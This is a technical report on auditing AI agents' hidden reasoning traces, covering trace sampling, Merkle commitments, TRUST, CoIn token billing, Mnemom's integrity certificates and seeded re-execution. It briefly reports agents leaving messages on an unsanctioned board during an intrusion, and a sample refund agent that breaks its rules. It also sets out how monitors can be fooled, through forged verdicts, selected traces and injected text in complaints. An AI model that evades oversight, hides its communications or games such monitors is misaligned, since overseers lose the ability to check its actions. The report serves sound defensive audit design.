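An investigation may need thousands of traces, and the company that holds them may hand over only some of them. The auditor then needs to know what share of the activity those traces cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators of the Hugging Face attack measured that share.

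OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had a separate record of the messages agents had left on their unsanctioned board. They drew 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check suggested that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

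OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for the board's address. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in this larger collection. It concluded that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity because many had gaps.

One failure in 100 is also consistent with a true shortfall of nearly 5%. Both sets of data came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not reveal anything missing from both. The comparison was still much stronger evidence than OpenAI's assurance that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts it supplied, because other transcripts could be missing even if those were complete. The retailer's auditor could sample the payment company's list of refunds in the same way.

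### Opening single steps

A Merkle tree over the eight steps of the trace lets the retailer open a single step. If the retailer chooses which step to open, it can mislead the auditor with genuine text. It might reveal "The product was faulty on arrival" and withhold "The customer is threatening a bad review, so pay something."

The auditor should therefore choose which steps to open, and only after the retailer has committed to them. Even a random choice can easily miss a single damaging step among eight. Opening two steps finds it 25% of the time, and opening four finds it 50%. Random sampling works better when the problem appears in many steps. If ten of the 50 steps in a longer trace were filler, a random sample of ten steps would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

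The retailer also decides where each step begins and ends. It could put most of the trace into one step and object to opening it, or split an embarrassing sentence so that neither half means much alone. A rule agreed in advance, such as starting a new step every 200 tokens or at every paragraph, removes that choice. The auditor should also be able to ask for the neighbouring steps, since a step like "so a small one will settle it" is hard to judge without the sentence before it.

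### Dividing the trace among auditors

A provider might object to showing any one person a whole trace, but accept several auditors who each see a part. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system. The system breaks a trace into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and records how the segments depend on one another. It sends arithmetic to ordinary programs, simpler judgements to language models and difficult ones to people.

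The auditors vote on their segments in two rounds. They first submit a hash of each vote, then reveal the votes once everyone has committed, so nobody can copy another auditor's vote. Each hash needs a salt, because votes, like verdicts, are easy to guess. These commitments cover only the votes. The trace segments go into a storage network that gives each file an address computed from its contents, so an altered segment would have a different address.

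A segment passes if enough of its auditors approve it, and a trace passes if the weighted total of its passing segments is high enough. Huang and colleagues assume in their calculations that language models misjudge 5% of segments, honest people misjudge 30%, and 10% of the people are malicious. At those rates, a majority of three language models would be right 99% of the time if their errors were independent, and a majority of five people would be right 73% of the time.

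Measured accuracy was much lower. On 200 annotated reasoning traces, TRUST reached 72.4%. The best single model reached 67.7%, so its error rate was about 32% instead of 5%. At that rate, three independent models voting by majority would be right 75% of the time. With 20% of the votes flipped to imitate corrupt auditors, TRUST fell to 63.4% and a simple majority of models fell to 61.4%. That two-point lead is smaller than the 3.8-point variation reported for TRUST's score.

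Another experiment tested whether models favour traces from their own family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44 percentage points more often than others. TRUST hid the source of each segment to remove this bias, but its accuracy in this test was 34.1%, against 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B judging alone. An auditor would gain little from removing the bias if accuracy fell that much.

In a small trial with 15 doctoral students and ten school-level mathematics problems, how the software cut up the traces made a large difference. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed errors and false alarms. People auditing without TRUST scored 0.77. TRUST's score dropped to 0.40 when the software cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths instead of by meaning. The fixed 200-token steps suggested above would therefore be harder to judge, although they would also be harder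 to manipulate.

Splitting a trace into segments by meaning is slow. Huang and colleagues put each of the five processing stages at 30 to 90 seconds with a general-purpose model, or up to seven and a half minutes per trace. Whoever runs this process also sees the whole text. The researchers expect splitting the trace to stop auditors from reconstructing it, but their main experiments measure accuracy, bias and incentives, not whether auditors could reconstruct it by pooling their segments.

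### CoIn and the hidden token count

A deployer checking a bill needs to know how many reasoning tokens the model generated, but may not need to read them. That number is hard to estimate from the question and answer alone. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The predictions came within 25% of the true length for only 20 to 29% of the traces, depending on the subject.

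*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the provider commit to the hidden tokens and open a small sample. The system uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. An auditor whom both sides trust chooses the embedding model.

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
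2. For each token, it joins the embedding of the whole block to the embedding of the token. The result is the token's fingerprint: E(block) ‖ E(token).
3. It hashes every fingerprint, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and gives the root to the auditor.
4. If the customer doubts the bill, they pick 30% of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider reveals those fingerprints with their Merkle proofs.
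5. The auditor checks the proofs and runs two tests of meaning on the fingerprints.

The Merkle proofs are meant to catch a provider that bills for tokens it cannot produce. The tests of meaning are meant to catch one that pads the trace with filler and commits to the filler too. In the token-to-block test, the auditor averages the embeddings of the sampled tokens and compares the result with the embedding of their block. In the block-to-answer test, the auditor compares the block with the model's final answer.

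Both tests use a small neural network, which receives two embeddings, a and b, in this form:

h = [a; b; a − b; a ⊙ b; cos(a, b)]

The semicolons join the lists end to end, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Each embedding has 384 numbers, so h has 1,537. The network returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two texts belong together.

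Another program, the verifier, decides from these scores whether the trace passes. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of verifier, a second neural network and a fixed rule that requires both average scores to exceed 0.6. If the trace fails, the customer picks more blocks, one at a time, until it passes or no blocks remain. If it never passes, the provider may have to show the customer the original text.

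The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 traces on medicine, programming, mathematics and general reasoning. They trained the system on 20,000 examples from each dataset and held back 1,000 for evaluation. They also tested it on a separate mathematics dataset. They added five kinds of filler to imitate fraud. The percentages below show how often each test classified its samples correctly.

| Material tested | Block-to-answer | Token-to-block |
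|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 99.7% | 91.2% |
| Tokens close in meaning to the real text | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Tokens copied from the question, trace or answer | 93.3% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning about other questions | 86.5% | not tested |
| Retrieved passages on similar subjects | 97.0% | not tested |
| Honest traces | 87.9% | 82.9% |

The highest average detection rate in the complete audit was 94.7%, which the neural-network verifier reached on traces with three fabricated tokens for every real one. A provider forging at that rate would be charging for four times the real reasoning. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from fraud on that scale, but 10% extra on millions of requests would still be a lot of money.

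Repeated audits could expose small frauds, but only if the system flags far fewer than 40% of honest traces. The two tests wrongly rejected 12% and 17% of honest samples, partly because real reasoning sometimes goes off topic. A language model also judged 36.7% of the real blocks rejected by the block-to-answer test to be unrelated to the answer. A false alarm that persists through the whole audit can force an honest provider to reveal the trace it wanted to protect.

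Sun and colleagues report that the audit exposes less than 40% of the embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. Those figures are for honest traces checked by the fixed-rule verifier. With 256-token blocks, the audit opened an average of 38% of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each, or 3.8% of the trace's tokens. The neural-network verifier, which achieved the 94.7%, is stricter with honest traces and so would open more of each one.

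### What CoIn can miss

Because the provider calculates every fingerprint itself, the auditor can check that a fingerprint belongs to the tree, but not that the model generated the token behind it. A provider could therefore have a cheap model write several pages of reasoning about the customer's question, add them to the trace and commit to the combined text. The experiments tested five kinds of filler, but none was new reasoning written for the same question. In the table, detection was weakest for tokens copied from the same conversation, which suggests that filler is harder to detect the more closely it resembles the real text.

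A provider can also lengthen the trace without fabricating anything. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* gives the example of a hidden instruction telling the model to "think as many steps as you can". The model would then generate every billed token, and neither a commitment nor a full opening of the trace would show that the extra tokens were unnecessary.

CoIn's Merkle tree has a flaw that lets a provider overstate the token count. The software fills the tree up to the next power of two by repeating the last hash, a shortcut like the one that caused trouble in Bitcoin. A trace of 5,000 tokens therefore gets a tree with 8,192 places, and the provider could bill for 8,192 tokens, 64% more than the model generated, without changing the root. Every Merkle proof for the extra tokens would also succeed. An attentive auditor might notice the same fingerprint in several supposedly different blocks,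 but the Merkle check alone would not reveal the overbilling. Numbering each fingerprint before hashing it, and signing the total, would fix this.

The repeated rounds may also have a weakness. In the published pseudocode, the software discards the earlier scores before it tests another block, so one convincing block would let a trace pass even if its other blocks had failed. The accompanying description suggests that the scores accumulate, which would be safer.

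The hashes in the tree have no salt, so an audit exposes more tokens than the provider opens. The Merkle proof for an opened token includes the hash of its neighbour:

H(E(block) ‖ E(neighbour))

The auditor has E(block) from the opened token and can compute the embedding of every token in the model's vocabulary, join each one to E(block), hash the result and look for a match. This takes an ordinary computer about a second for a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and fingerprints of about three kilobytes. If the provider opened the token "bad", the auditor might discover that the next one was "review". The attack works only if the auditor and the provider get exactly the same numbers from the embedding model, which the auditor can check on the opened token.

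The next hash in the proof covers two more tokens, and a fast graphics card could test all of the roughly 17 billion possible pairs in about two seconds. Each opened token can therefore reveal three others. If the provider opens a random tenth of a block, the auditor can recover about 34% of it, because a group of four tokens has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of containing at least one opened token. A separate salt for every fingerprint would stop the attack.

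The block embeddings can also reveal what the hidden text means. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the exposed tokens, along with documents retrieved using the embeddings, and asked it to reconstruct the hidden text of 100 mathematics examples. The reconstructions shared few phrases with the originals, but the researchers concluded that they preserved the core meaning. That may be acceptable to a provider worried about rivals copying its traces word for word, but it would not protect a customer whose sensitive complaint was in the hidden text.

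### Proving a property of an unopened trace

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid these leaks. It shows that a calculation on hidden data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. For a trace x with salt s and published commitment c, the retailer or provider would prove a statement of this form:

"I know s and x such that SHA-256(s ‖ x) = c, and x has property P."

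The property might be that the trace contains 1,024 tokens, that the word "review" does not appear in it, or that a particular classifier labels it harmless. The proof must also show that the trace matches the commitment c, because otherwise the prover could use any text that has the property.

Proving that the trace matches c already takes considerable computation. Software for such proofs usually turns a calculation into a list of simple equations, and a common version of SHA-256 needs roughly 27,000 of them for every 64 bytes. A 5,000-token trace of about 20,000 bytes would need more than eight million. Some newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, were designed for these proofs and need about a hundredth as many. A company that expects to prove properties of a trace later should consider adding a Poseidon commitment when it records the trace, because it can't backdate one after a dispute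 begins.

Once a proof covers the hash computation, proving the trace's length in characters takes little extra work. Proving its length in tokens is harder if the provider committed to text, because the proof must also show that the tokenizer split the text correctly. Proving the token count is much easier if the provider committed to the token IDs.

Proving a classifier's output takes far more equations than proving the hash. A language model with ten million weights, which is tiny by current standards, performs about ten million multiplications per token. For 5,000 tokens, that is 50 billion multiplications, roughly 6,000 times the number of equations for the hash. Specialised proof systems handle large groups of multiplications more efficiently than one equation at a time. Huang and colleagues cite two lines of work from 2024 that use such systems for machine-learning calculations, but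 point out that they establish whether a computation is correct, not whether the reasoning is good. Mnemom's zero-knowledge proof similarly concerns the rules that produce a verdict.

CoIn's matching network needs only about 600,000 multiplications per comparison, so proving that a score exceeded 0.6 would take fairly little computation. The provider would also have to prove that the embeddings came from the committed text, which would take more because it means proving a run of the embedding model on every block. Without that second proof, the provider could invent embeddings that scored well.

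If the retailer knows in advance which classifier the auditor will use, it can rewrite a trace until the classifier accepts it and then commit to the rewritten version. An auditor can make this harder by naming the test only after the commitment. The retailer also has to limit the number of questions, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, and twenty well-chosen questions could identify one customer among a million.

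If both sides trust an auditor, the auditor can read the trace under a confidentiality agreement, run the classifier and report only the result, which takes very little effort. A zero-knowledge proof is mainly useful when the holder will not show the trace to anyone.

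## Tying an analysis to the reasoning it claims to have read

The retailer's record puts the verdict "clear" next to a hash of the agent's reasoning. An auditor who opens the trace and confirms that it matches the hash still doesn't know whether the verdict came from that trace. Someone may have run the analyser on another ticket's trace, or nobody may have run it.

Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026), one of the designs behind the refund example, covers the whole path from trace to verdict and attaches a cryptographic proof. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company itself. On the programmers' site DEV, Mnemom gives its location as San Francisco and lists one employee. Its founder, Garden, wrote the posts that describe the proofs.

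### From trace to certificate

Mnemom's software is a gateway between the agent and the provider. It passes each response to the agent and keeps a copy for analysis. The operator is whoever runs the gateway, which may be Mnemom or a retailer that installs the open-source code. The record of the refund would be made as follows.

1. The gateway extracts the reasoning block from the response. With a commercial model, this contains at most a summary of the trace.
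2. It writes a prompt for the analyser, made up of a short version of the rule card, a list of hard limits and worries, the results of recent checks and the reasoning itself.
3. The analyser, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Mnemom's example, returns observations. Each concern has a category, a severity and a description.
4. A small program turns the observations into a verdict by fixed rules, such as a weight for each category and a threshold for each verdict.
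5. The software computes the input commitment and signs it with the verdict, then adds the record to a hash chain and a Merkle tree.
6. For some verdicts, it also makes a zero-knowledge proof that the program in step 4 followed its rules.

Mnemom calls the resulting file an integrity certificate. Garden says anyone can check a certificate in a web browser without contacting the company. He concedes that Mnemom's own servers publish the root of the tree, and a compromised operator could publish a different root, so the retailer would still need an outsider to hold the root.

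According to Garden's description, the signature covers the verdict and the hashes but not the observations, the confidence score or the analyser's name. The hash chain and the tree also omit them. If a verdict has no zero-knowledge proof, the operator could apparently rewrite the list of concerns months later without failing any check. Including a hash of the observations in the signed record would prevent this.

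The certificate also doesn't show that the analysis came before the refund. Garden writes in *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the gateway forwards the response without delay and runs the analysis in the background. Mnemom says the analysis takes about two seconds, and a payment system can issue a refund in less time than that. A retailer that wants to claim it supervised each refund has to hold the payment until the verdict arrives and record when each occurred.

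### What the proof covers

Garden puts the cost of the proof in step 6 at about $0.005, and estimates that proving a large language model's whole run would cost $1,000 to $10,000 or more. Mnemom's proof is cheap because it leaves the analyser out and covers only the rules, which take roughly 10,000 processor steps.

Mnemom makes the proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. Succinct, which makes a zkVM called SP1, describes the result as a proof that f(x) = y for a given program f. Whoever makes the proof supplies the input x, and the proof does not show where x came from.

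Garden's posts name two zkVMs. He names RISC Zero in the post that sets out the certificate format, but SP1 in *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing* (Garden, 2026) and several other posts from February and March 2026. The company may have switched, or may use both. An auditor has to know which system made a given proof, because the two need different software to check it. The version also matters. Researchers at zkSecurity found seven bugs across SP1 and two other zkVMs, and reproduced a known bug in RISC Zero that undermined soundness, the property that stops anyone from proving a false statement.

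Write T for the trace, c for its published hash, O for the observations, R for the settings of the rules and v for the verdict. The program f applies the rules, and A is the analyser, which reads the trace together with the rest of its prompt, K. Mnemom's proof establishes

v = f(O, R)

but the retailer's claim about its refund agent needs all three of these:

c = H(T)  
O = A(T, K)  
v = f(O, R)

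The middle line is missing from the proof, and so, apparently, is the first.

Suppose the refund trace again reads, "The rules forbid refunds, but the customer is upset, so a small one will settle it." An honest operator would run the analyser, get back a serious concern and record a violation. A dishonest operator could hash the same trace but run the rules on observations from a harmless ticket about late delivery, or skip the analyser and enter an empty list of concerns. The rules would return "clear" in both cases, and the proof would be valid because the program applied the rules correctly to the observations it received.

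Garden points out that the program works out the verdict from the concerns and ignores the one the operator stated. This stops an operator from listing a damning concern and reporting a verdict of "clear", but the operator can still cheat by deleting the concern.

Sigma Prime's *SP1 and zkVMs*, a guide for security auditors, treats whoever makes a proof as potentially malicious. That assumption matters for Mnemom's program because Garden lists the observations, input hashes and rule settings as private inputs, so a person checking the proof sees only what the program writes to its public output, called the journal. Garden says that each certificate includes the journal, but he doesn't say what the journal contains. If the journal leaves out the hashes, the operator could attach one proof to any number of certificates with the same verdict. If it leaves out the settings, the operator could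 have raised the threshold so far that nothing counted as a violation.

*ZK Proof Details*, from Succinct, describes another SP1 program that shows how to prove the first line. It proves that a photograph matches the signed description of its origin. The program receives the whole photograph, computes its hash inside the proof and compares it with the hash in the description, so nobody can attach the description to another picture. Mnemom's program could do the same with the trace. It probably doesn't now, because hashing a long trace would take far more than 10,000 processor steps.

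Even then, the proof would show only that the operator had the right trace when it made the proof. The program could also require every concern to quote a passage that appears in the trace. That would expose concerns invented to discredit an agent, but not a false "clear", which has no concerns to check.

Mnemom refers readers to a 2,214-line specification, which may include checks that the posts leave out. An auditor should read the specification and the proving program's source code to find out what the journal contains and whether any step hashes the trace. Neither could supply the middle line through this proof, because Garden says the proof doesn't cover the analyser's run.

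He also writes that the proof "does not prove that the analysis model's observations are correct", but his examples are all honest mistakes, such as an analyser that misses a violation or reports one that isn't there. The proof also doesn't show that the observations came from an analyser at all. As he describes the proof layer, customers would still have to take on trust "that we actually ran the analysis", although he claims earlier in the same post that it removes the need for that trust.

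### Which verdicts get a proof

Mnemom proves every "boundary_violation" verdict and a random 10% of the others. This protects an agent's owner from an unfounded accusation better than it protects the customer from a false "clear". The retailer has no reason to fake a violation, and a false "clear" on the refund has a 90% chance of getting no proof.

If the operator issues ten false "clear" verdicts, the chance that none of them is selected for a proof is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It would have to issue 29 for the chance that at least one is selected to exceed 95%. These figures overstate the chance of detection, because a proof of the rules exposes a false verdict only if the operator left the true observations in place. An operator that replaced the observations could pass every proof, even if all its verdicts were selected.

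The operator also runs the sampler. Garden argues that the sampler picks verdicts to check only after the analysis has finished, so the analysis software cannot take the selection into account. This would help if different companies controlled the sampler and the analysis software. An operator that controls both can draw the sample first and falsify only the verdicts left out, or redraw it when it dislikes the result.

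An outsider can take the choice away from the operator. Once the operator has published a root covering the day's records, the outsider publishes a random value z, and the operator has to prove record n if

SHA-256(z ‖ hₙ) < 2²⁵⁶ / 10

where hₙ is the hash of the record. About one record in ten meets this condition, and anyone can work out which ones. The operator cannot predict them, and a missing proof is obvious. Each record has to include a hash of the observations already, or the operator could write convenient ones after seeing z.

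At half a cent per proof, the operator could also prove every verdict instead of a sample. Proofs for a million verdicts would cost about $5,000, compared with about $500 for a tenth of them. Nobody would then need to choose a sample, but the observations would be as open to forgery as before.

### Four ways to supply the missing link

To tie the observations to the trace, someone other than the operator has to repeat the analysis, or there has to be evidence beyond the operator's word that the first run was done as reported.

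| Remedy | Extra cost per verdict | Who else sees the trace | Whom or what the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the trace and repeat the analysis | About a cent, plus the auditor's time | The auditor and the company that runs the analyser | The company that runs the analyser the second time |
| Run the analyser in an enclave | The use of special hardware | Nobody, if the analyser runs inside | The maker of the chip and the software inside |
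| Prove the run of a small analyser | Much more computing than the run itself | Nobody | The proof system and its software |
| Use several independent analysers | One more analysis for each | Every added analyser | That the analysers do not collude |

The one-cent estimate assumes an analysis that reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Repeating an analysis therefore costs roughly as much as proving its rules, and it tests the part of the work that the proof doesn't cover. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, because the retailer has to open the trace.

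### Repeating the analysis

To repeat the analysis, the auditor checks the opened trace against its hash, gives the analyser the same input and compares the new observations with the recorded ones. The hashes in Mnemom's certificate are not enough for this. The analyser reads a short version of the rule card, so a hash of the full card does not establish the exact words in the prompt. The operator should commit to the finished prompt and the analyser's version, settings and raw output.

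Other proposals from the same period tie a result more closely to its inputs:

- Stone's draft standard for agent logs includes a hash of the scanning program's file, which ties a result to one version of the code. A retailer that ran an open-weight analyser could hash the model's weights in the same way.
- IETF's *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026), which is also only a draft, describes a receipt that ties each decision about a tool call to the exact request, configuration, context and rules.
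- *ERC-8274*, a proposal for software on the Ethereum blockchain, defines a common way to check proofs about AI models. The check takes a hash of the model's input together with a hash of its output.

With the tagged hash D that the input commitment used, the refund record could include

a = D("analysis", p ‖ o ‖ m)

where p is the hash of the prompt, o the hash of the raw observations and m the hash of the analyser's version and settings. The operator could still write false observations, but it would have to do so on the day, and anyone who repeated the analysis could compare the results with a fixed text.

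Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Some models accept a seed, a number that starts their random choices, which can reduce this variation. The example settings in Mnemom's *agent-integrity-proto*, the page for its Python software, include the analyser's name, address, access key and token limit, but no seed. The date in the analyser's name identifies its version, but the provider may have retired that version by the time a customer complains.

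Without a seed, one contrary result proves little. If the analyser reports a concern in 95 of 100 repeats on the refund trace, an honest operator still had about a 5% chance of recording "clear". A larger sample gives stronger evidence. Suppose the auditor opens 200 "clear" records and repeats each analysis once, and tests show that the analyser contradicts itself on 5% of reruns. Honest records would produce about ten contradictions, so forty would be almost impossible unless some records were false.

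If the operator picks the recorded seed, it can try one seed after another and record only the run that gives a "clear". If the analyser clears a bad trace once in ten attempts, this takes ten runs on average and costs about nine cents. Every later check would succeed, because that seed does give that answer. Deriving the seed from the hash of the trace does not solve the problem, since the operator can change the salt to get a new hash. The seed should depend on a random value that an outsider supplies after the operator has committed to the trace.

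Opening the trace also lets the auditor read it. For the disputed refund, this matters more than the second run, because the auditor can see, without relying on the analyser, that the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Nobody can read a million traces, so the verdict on routine tickets would still depend on the analyser.

### Running the analyser out of the operator's reach

An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement of which program it ran. It can tie the verdict to the trace only if the program inside receives the trace, hashes it, writes the prompt, runs the analyser, applies the rules and signs the hash with the verdict. If the operator runs only the rules in the enclave and passes in the observations from outside, the signature, like Mnemom's proof, doesn't show that the observations came from the trace.

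If the analyser is a commercial model such as Claude Haiku, it can run outside the enclave. The enclave then holds only the gateway, which sends the prompt to the provider over an encrypted connection and signs the response. TLSNotary, the protocol that splits the keys of a connection with a notary, could serve the same purpose without special hardware. It can authenticate both what the retailer sent and what the server returned, and so show that a prompt containing this trace led to these observations. In both arrangements, the analyser's provider reads the trace, and the auditor has to trust that the provider ran the model it named.

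Both also let the operator repeat the analysis and keep the most lenient result, for example by sending the same trace to the enclave ten times or notarising ten sessions. The enclave should number its runs and include the number in the signed statement, and it has to keep the counter where the operator cannot reset it. A notary could count the sessions.

Enclaves don't protect against every attack. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's security guarantees for its protected H100 processors exclude sophisticated physical attacks. These attacks are a greater concern if the retailer keeps the machine in its own building than if it rents one from a cloud company.

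A signed statement about the program does not show that the program's analysis is sound. If the prompt inside the enclave tells the analyser to ignore sums below 50, the analyser will clear the partial refund, and the signature will still be genuine. The auditor has to read the prompt, so the operator has to give them access to it.

### Proving a small analyser's run

A single zero-knowledge proof could cover all three lines above if the analyser were small enough. The operator would prove that it knows a trace with the published hash, that a particular model produces certain observations from the trace, and that the rules turn those observations into the stated verdict. Nobody else would need to see the trace or trust a chip.

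Researchers disagree about how large a model such proofs can handle. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) says they are still infeasible for large models. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *zkAgent* that they proved a complete run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds. An analyser that reads one trace and returns a short list of concerns does less work than many agents, so proving its run may be practical sooner than proving an agent's.

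A retailer that wanted such proofs today would probably choose a classifier, a small model that returns a score for each kind of concern instead of a written description. Fixed rules can easily use these scores. But a small classifier is more likely to miss a violation that is worded politely, and it gives the auditor no explanation for its scores. The operator can also reword a trace until it passes, because the test is known in advance, so this remedy depends on separate evidence that the agent's model wrote the text.

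### Asking several analysers

The retailer could instead send each trace to three analysers run by different companies. Each analyser would hash the text it received and sign that hash together with its observations. The retailer could no longer invent a "clear" result by itself, because it would need three signatures on the hash in its record. The companies should receive the trace at the same time and answer without seeing one another's results.

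Garden reports that Mnemom's system detected 91.8% of the attacks that the company's own agents made on it in a continuous test. Suppose three analysers each missed attacks at the same 8.2% rate, and their mistakes were independent. A majority vote would then miss 1.9% of attacks, and a rule that flags a trace if any analyser raises a concern would miss about 0.06%. The second rule would also raise more false alarms. If each analyser wrongly flagged 5% of harmless traces, this rule would flag about 14% of them.

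Analysers trained on similar data or given the same prompt are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If all three always missed the same attacks, the vote would still miss 8.2%. Using different models and separately written prompts should help, and the auditor can measure how much by counting how often the analysers fail on the same traces. All three also read whatever text the retailer gives them, so if the retailer sends a substituted trace, they will sign the hash of the substitute even when working correctly.

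### Where the analyser has to use judgment

An analyser could easily misjudge the refund case. The sample rule card in Garden's post forbids the agent to issue refunds, but also tells it to pass billing requests over 500 to a person. One analyser could read the second rule as leaving smaller sums to the agent, and so judge a refund of 12.50 to be allowed. Another could treat the ban as absolute. Repeating the run, attesting it or proving it would confirm only that the analyser produced its verdict, whichever reading it used.

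In the same post's example of a violation, the agent "considered" using a forbidden payment system. By that standard, an agent that thinks of issuing a refund, remembers the rule and drops the idea might get the same verdict as one that pays it. The card should specify whether it forbids considering such an action or taking it, because the operator's rules can count only the concerns the analyser reports.

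The trace may also contain text meant for the analyser. If the customer's complaint includes the sentence "This refund complies with company policy", the agent may copy it into its reasoning, and the analyser could mistake it for a finding. Mnemom acknowledges that sophisticated hostile text can fool the analyser.

An auditor can measure these weaknesses without opening any customer's trace. They write, say, 100 traces about refunds, half of which break the card's rules, and run them through the recorded version of the analyser with the recorded prompt. They then count how often the analyser misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. The set should include agents that consider a refund and decline it, sums just below and above 500, and complaints that quote the rules to the agent. The auditor should keep the traces secret until the test so that the operator cannot tune the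 prompt to them.

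## Tying the recorded trace to the model's actual run

Suppose the provider of the retailer's model hashes every raw trace and returns the hash with the response. After the customer complains, the provider reveals the trace behind the refund. The hash matches, and the text is a sensible weighing of the product's fault against the price. The auditor still doesn't know whether the model wrote this text while deciding on the refund, because the hash would match any text the provider had committed to.

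In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) address the same problem in fine-tuning, the extra training that a company may pay a contractor to do. A dishonest contractor could skip the work and submit invented records. Their system has the contractor commit to a salted hash of each training step, but they point out that "a valid hash alone does not certify execution", so the auditor has to repeat some of the steps and compare the results.

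### Substituted and selected traces

The provider could commit to a trace that another model wrote to lead up to the same refund. It could also run the right model on the right ticket several times and record the most presentable trace. If one run in five leaves the broken rule unmentioned, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one such trace. Selecting a trace is harder to detect than substituting one, because the right model did write the text.

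A hidden instruction, such as "Do not mention company policy in your reasoning", achieves the same result in a single run. The retailer could add one to its own part of the prompt. It could also send the same ticket to the provider many times, but the provider's list of requests would show the repeats.

### Fixing the inputs before the run

To rule out these tricks, the auditor needs the provider to commit, before the run, to everything that determines the model's output:

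- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training
- the complete prompt as token IDs, including the provider's own instructions and the results of earlier tool calls
- the settings, such as the numerical precision, the software version and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token
- the random seed

The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the software then picks a token partly at random, favouring high scores. The random numbers come from the seed. As with the analyser's seed, a provider that chose it alone could try several and record the run it liked best, so it has to share the choice with an outsider:

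1. The provider publishes a hash of the weights, software and settings once for each version of the model.
2. For each request, it picks a secret random value p and sends an outside log the hash of p and a salted hash of the prompt.
3. The log accepts one entry for the request and replies with a random value z.
4. The provider runs the model with the seed SHA-256(p ‖ z), then commits to the trace and the answer.

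The provider can't control the seed because it fixed p before seeing z, and the log's operator can't control the seed without knowing p. A public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, could supply z instead.

The provider could still look at an unwelcome trace, claim the computer crashed, and ask for a new seed. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, discuss this problem for a related audit and conclude that a retry must not offer a second chance. Here, the simplest rule is to reuse the original seed for any retry.

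### Running the trace through the model again

With these commitments in place, the auditor can check the trace by re-execution, which means running the model again on the recorded inputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that doesn't require the auditor to generate the text again.

1. The provider opens the prompt, the trace and p. The auditor checks them against the hashes and recomputes the seed.
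2. The auditor feeds the prompt, trace and answer to the committed model as one finished text. The model computes the logits for every position in a single pass, often at three to five times the speed of generating the text.
3. At each position, the auditor recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the software should have picked.
4. The auditor compares that token with the recorded one.

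Most current software, including vLLM, makes the random choice by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total:

score = logit + temperature × random number

Suppose the two leading candidates at one point in the refund trace are "pay", with a logit of 5.0, and "escalate", with 4.6. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.2 and 0.9. Adding these to the logits gives scores of 5.2 and 5.5, so the software should have picked "escalate". If the recorded trace has "pay", the gap between the expected token's score and the recorded token's score is 0.3. If the recorded token is the expected one, the gap is zero.

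A trace from another model, or from the right model with the wrong seed, produces gaps throughout. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens on two models with eight billion weights. Most reasoning traces are longer than that, so this check would catch a provider that ran the refund ticket ten times and recorded the trace it preferred. Feeding in the answer as well stops the provider from pairing a genuine trace with an answer from a different run.

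### Rounding differences between machines

Honest runs also produce a few mismatches, because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice, but computes 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. The order of additions on a graphics processor may depend on the type of chip, the software or the number of other customers' requests it is handling.

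When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, and produced 80 different outputs. An auditor who generated the trace again would therefore often get a different text even if the provider was honest. Feeding the recorded tokens into the model avoids this problem, because a mismatch at one position doesn't carry over to the next.

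In the researchers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. The auditor decides how much mismatch to accept by measuring honest runs on trusted machines. The researchers set the limit so that 1% of honest samples would raise a false alarm. At that setting, about 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights had been cut to four bits each, a common way to save money. Detecting smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one larger model running on a mixture of chips, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

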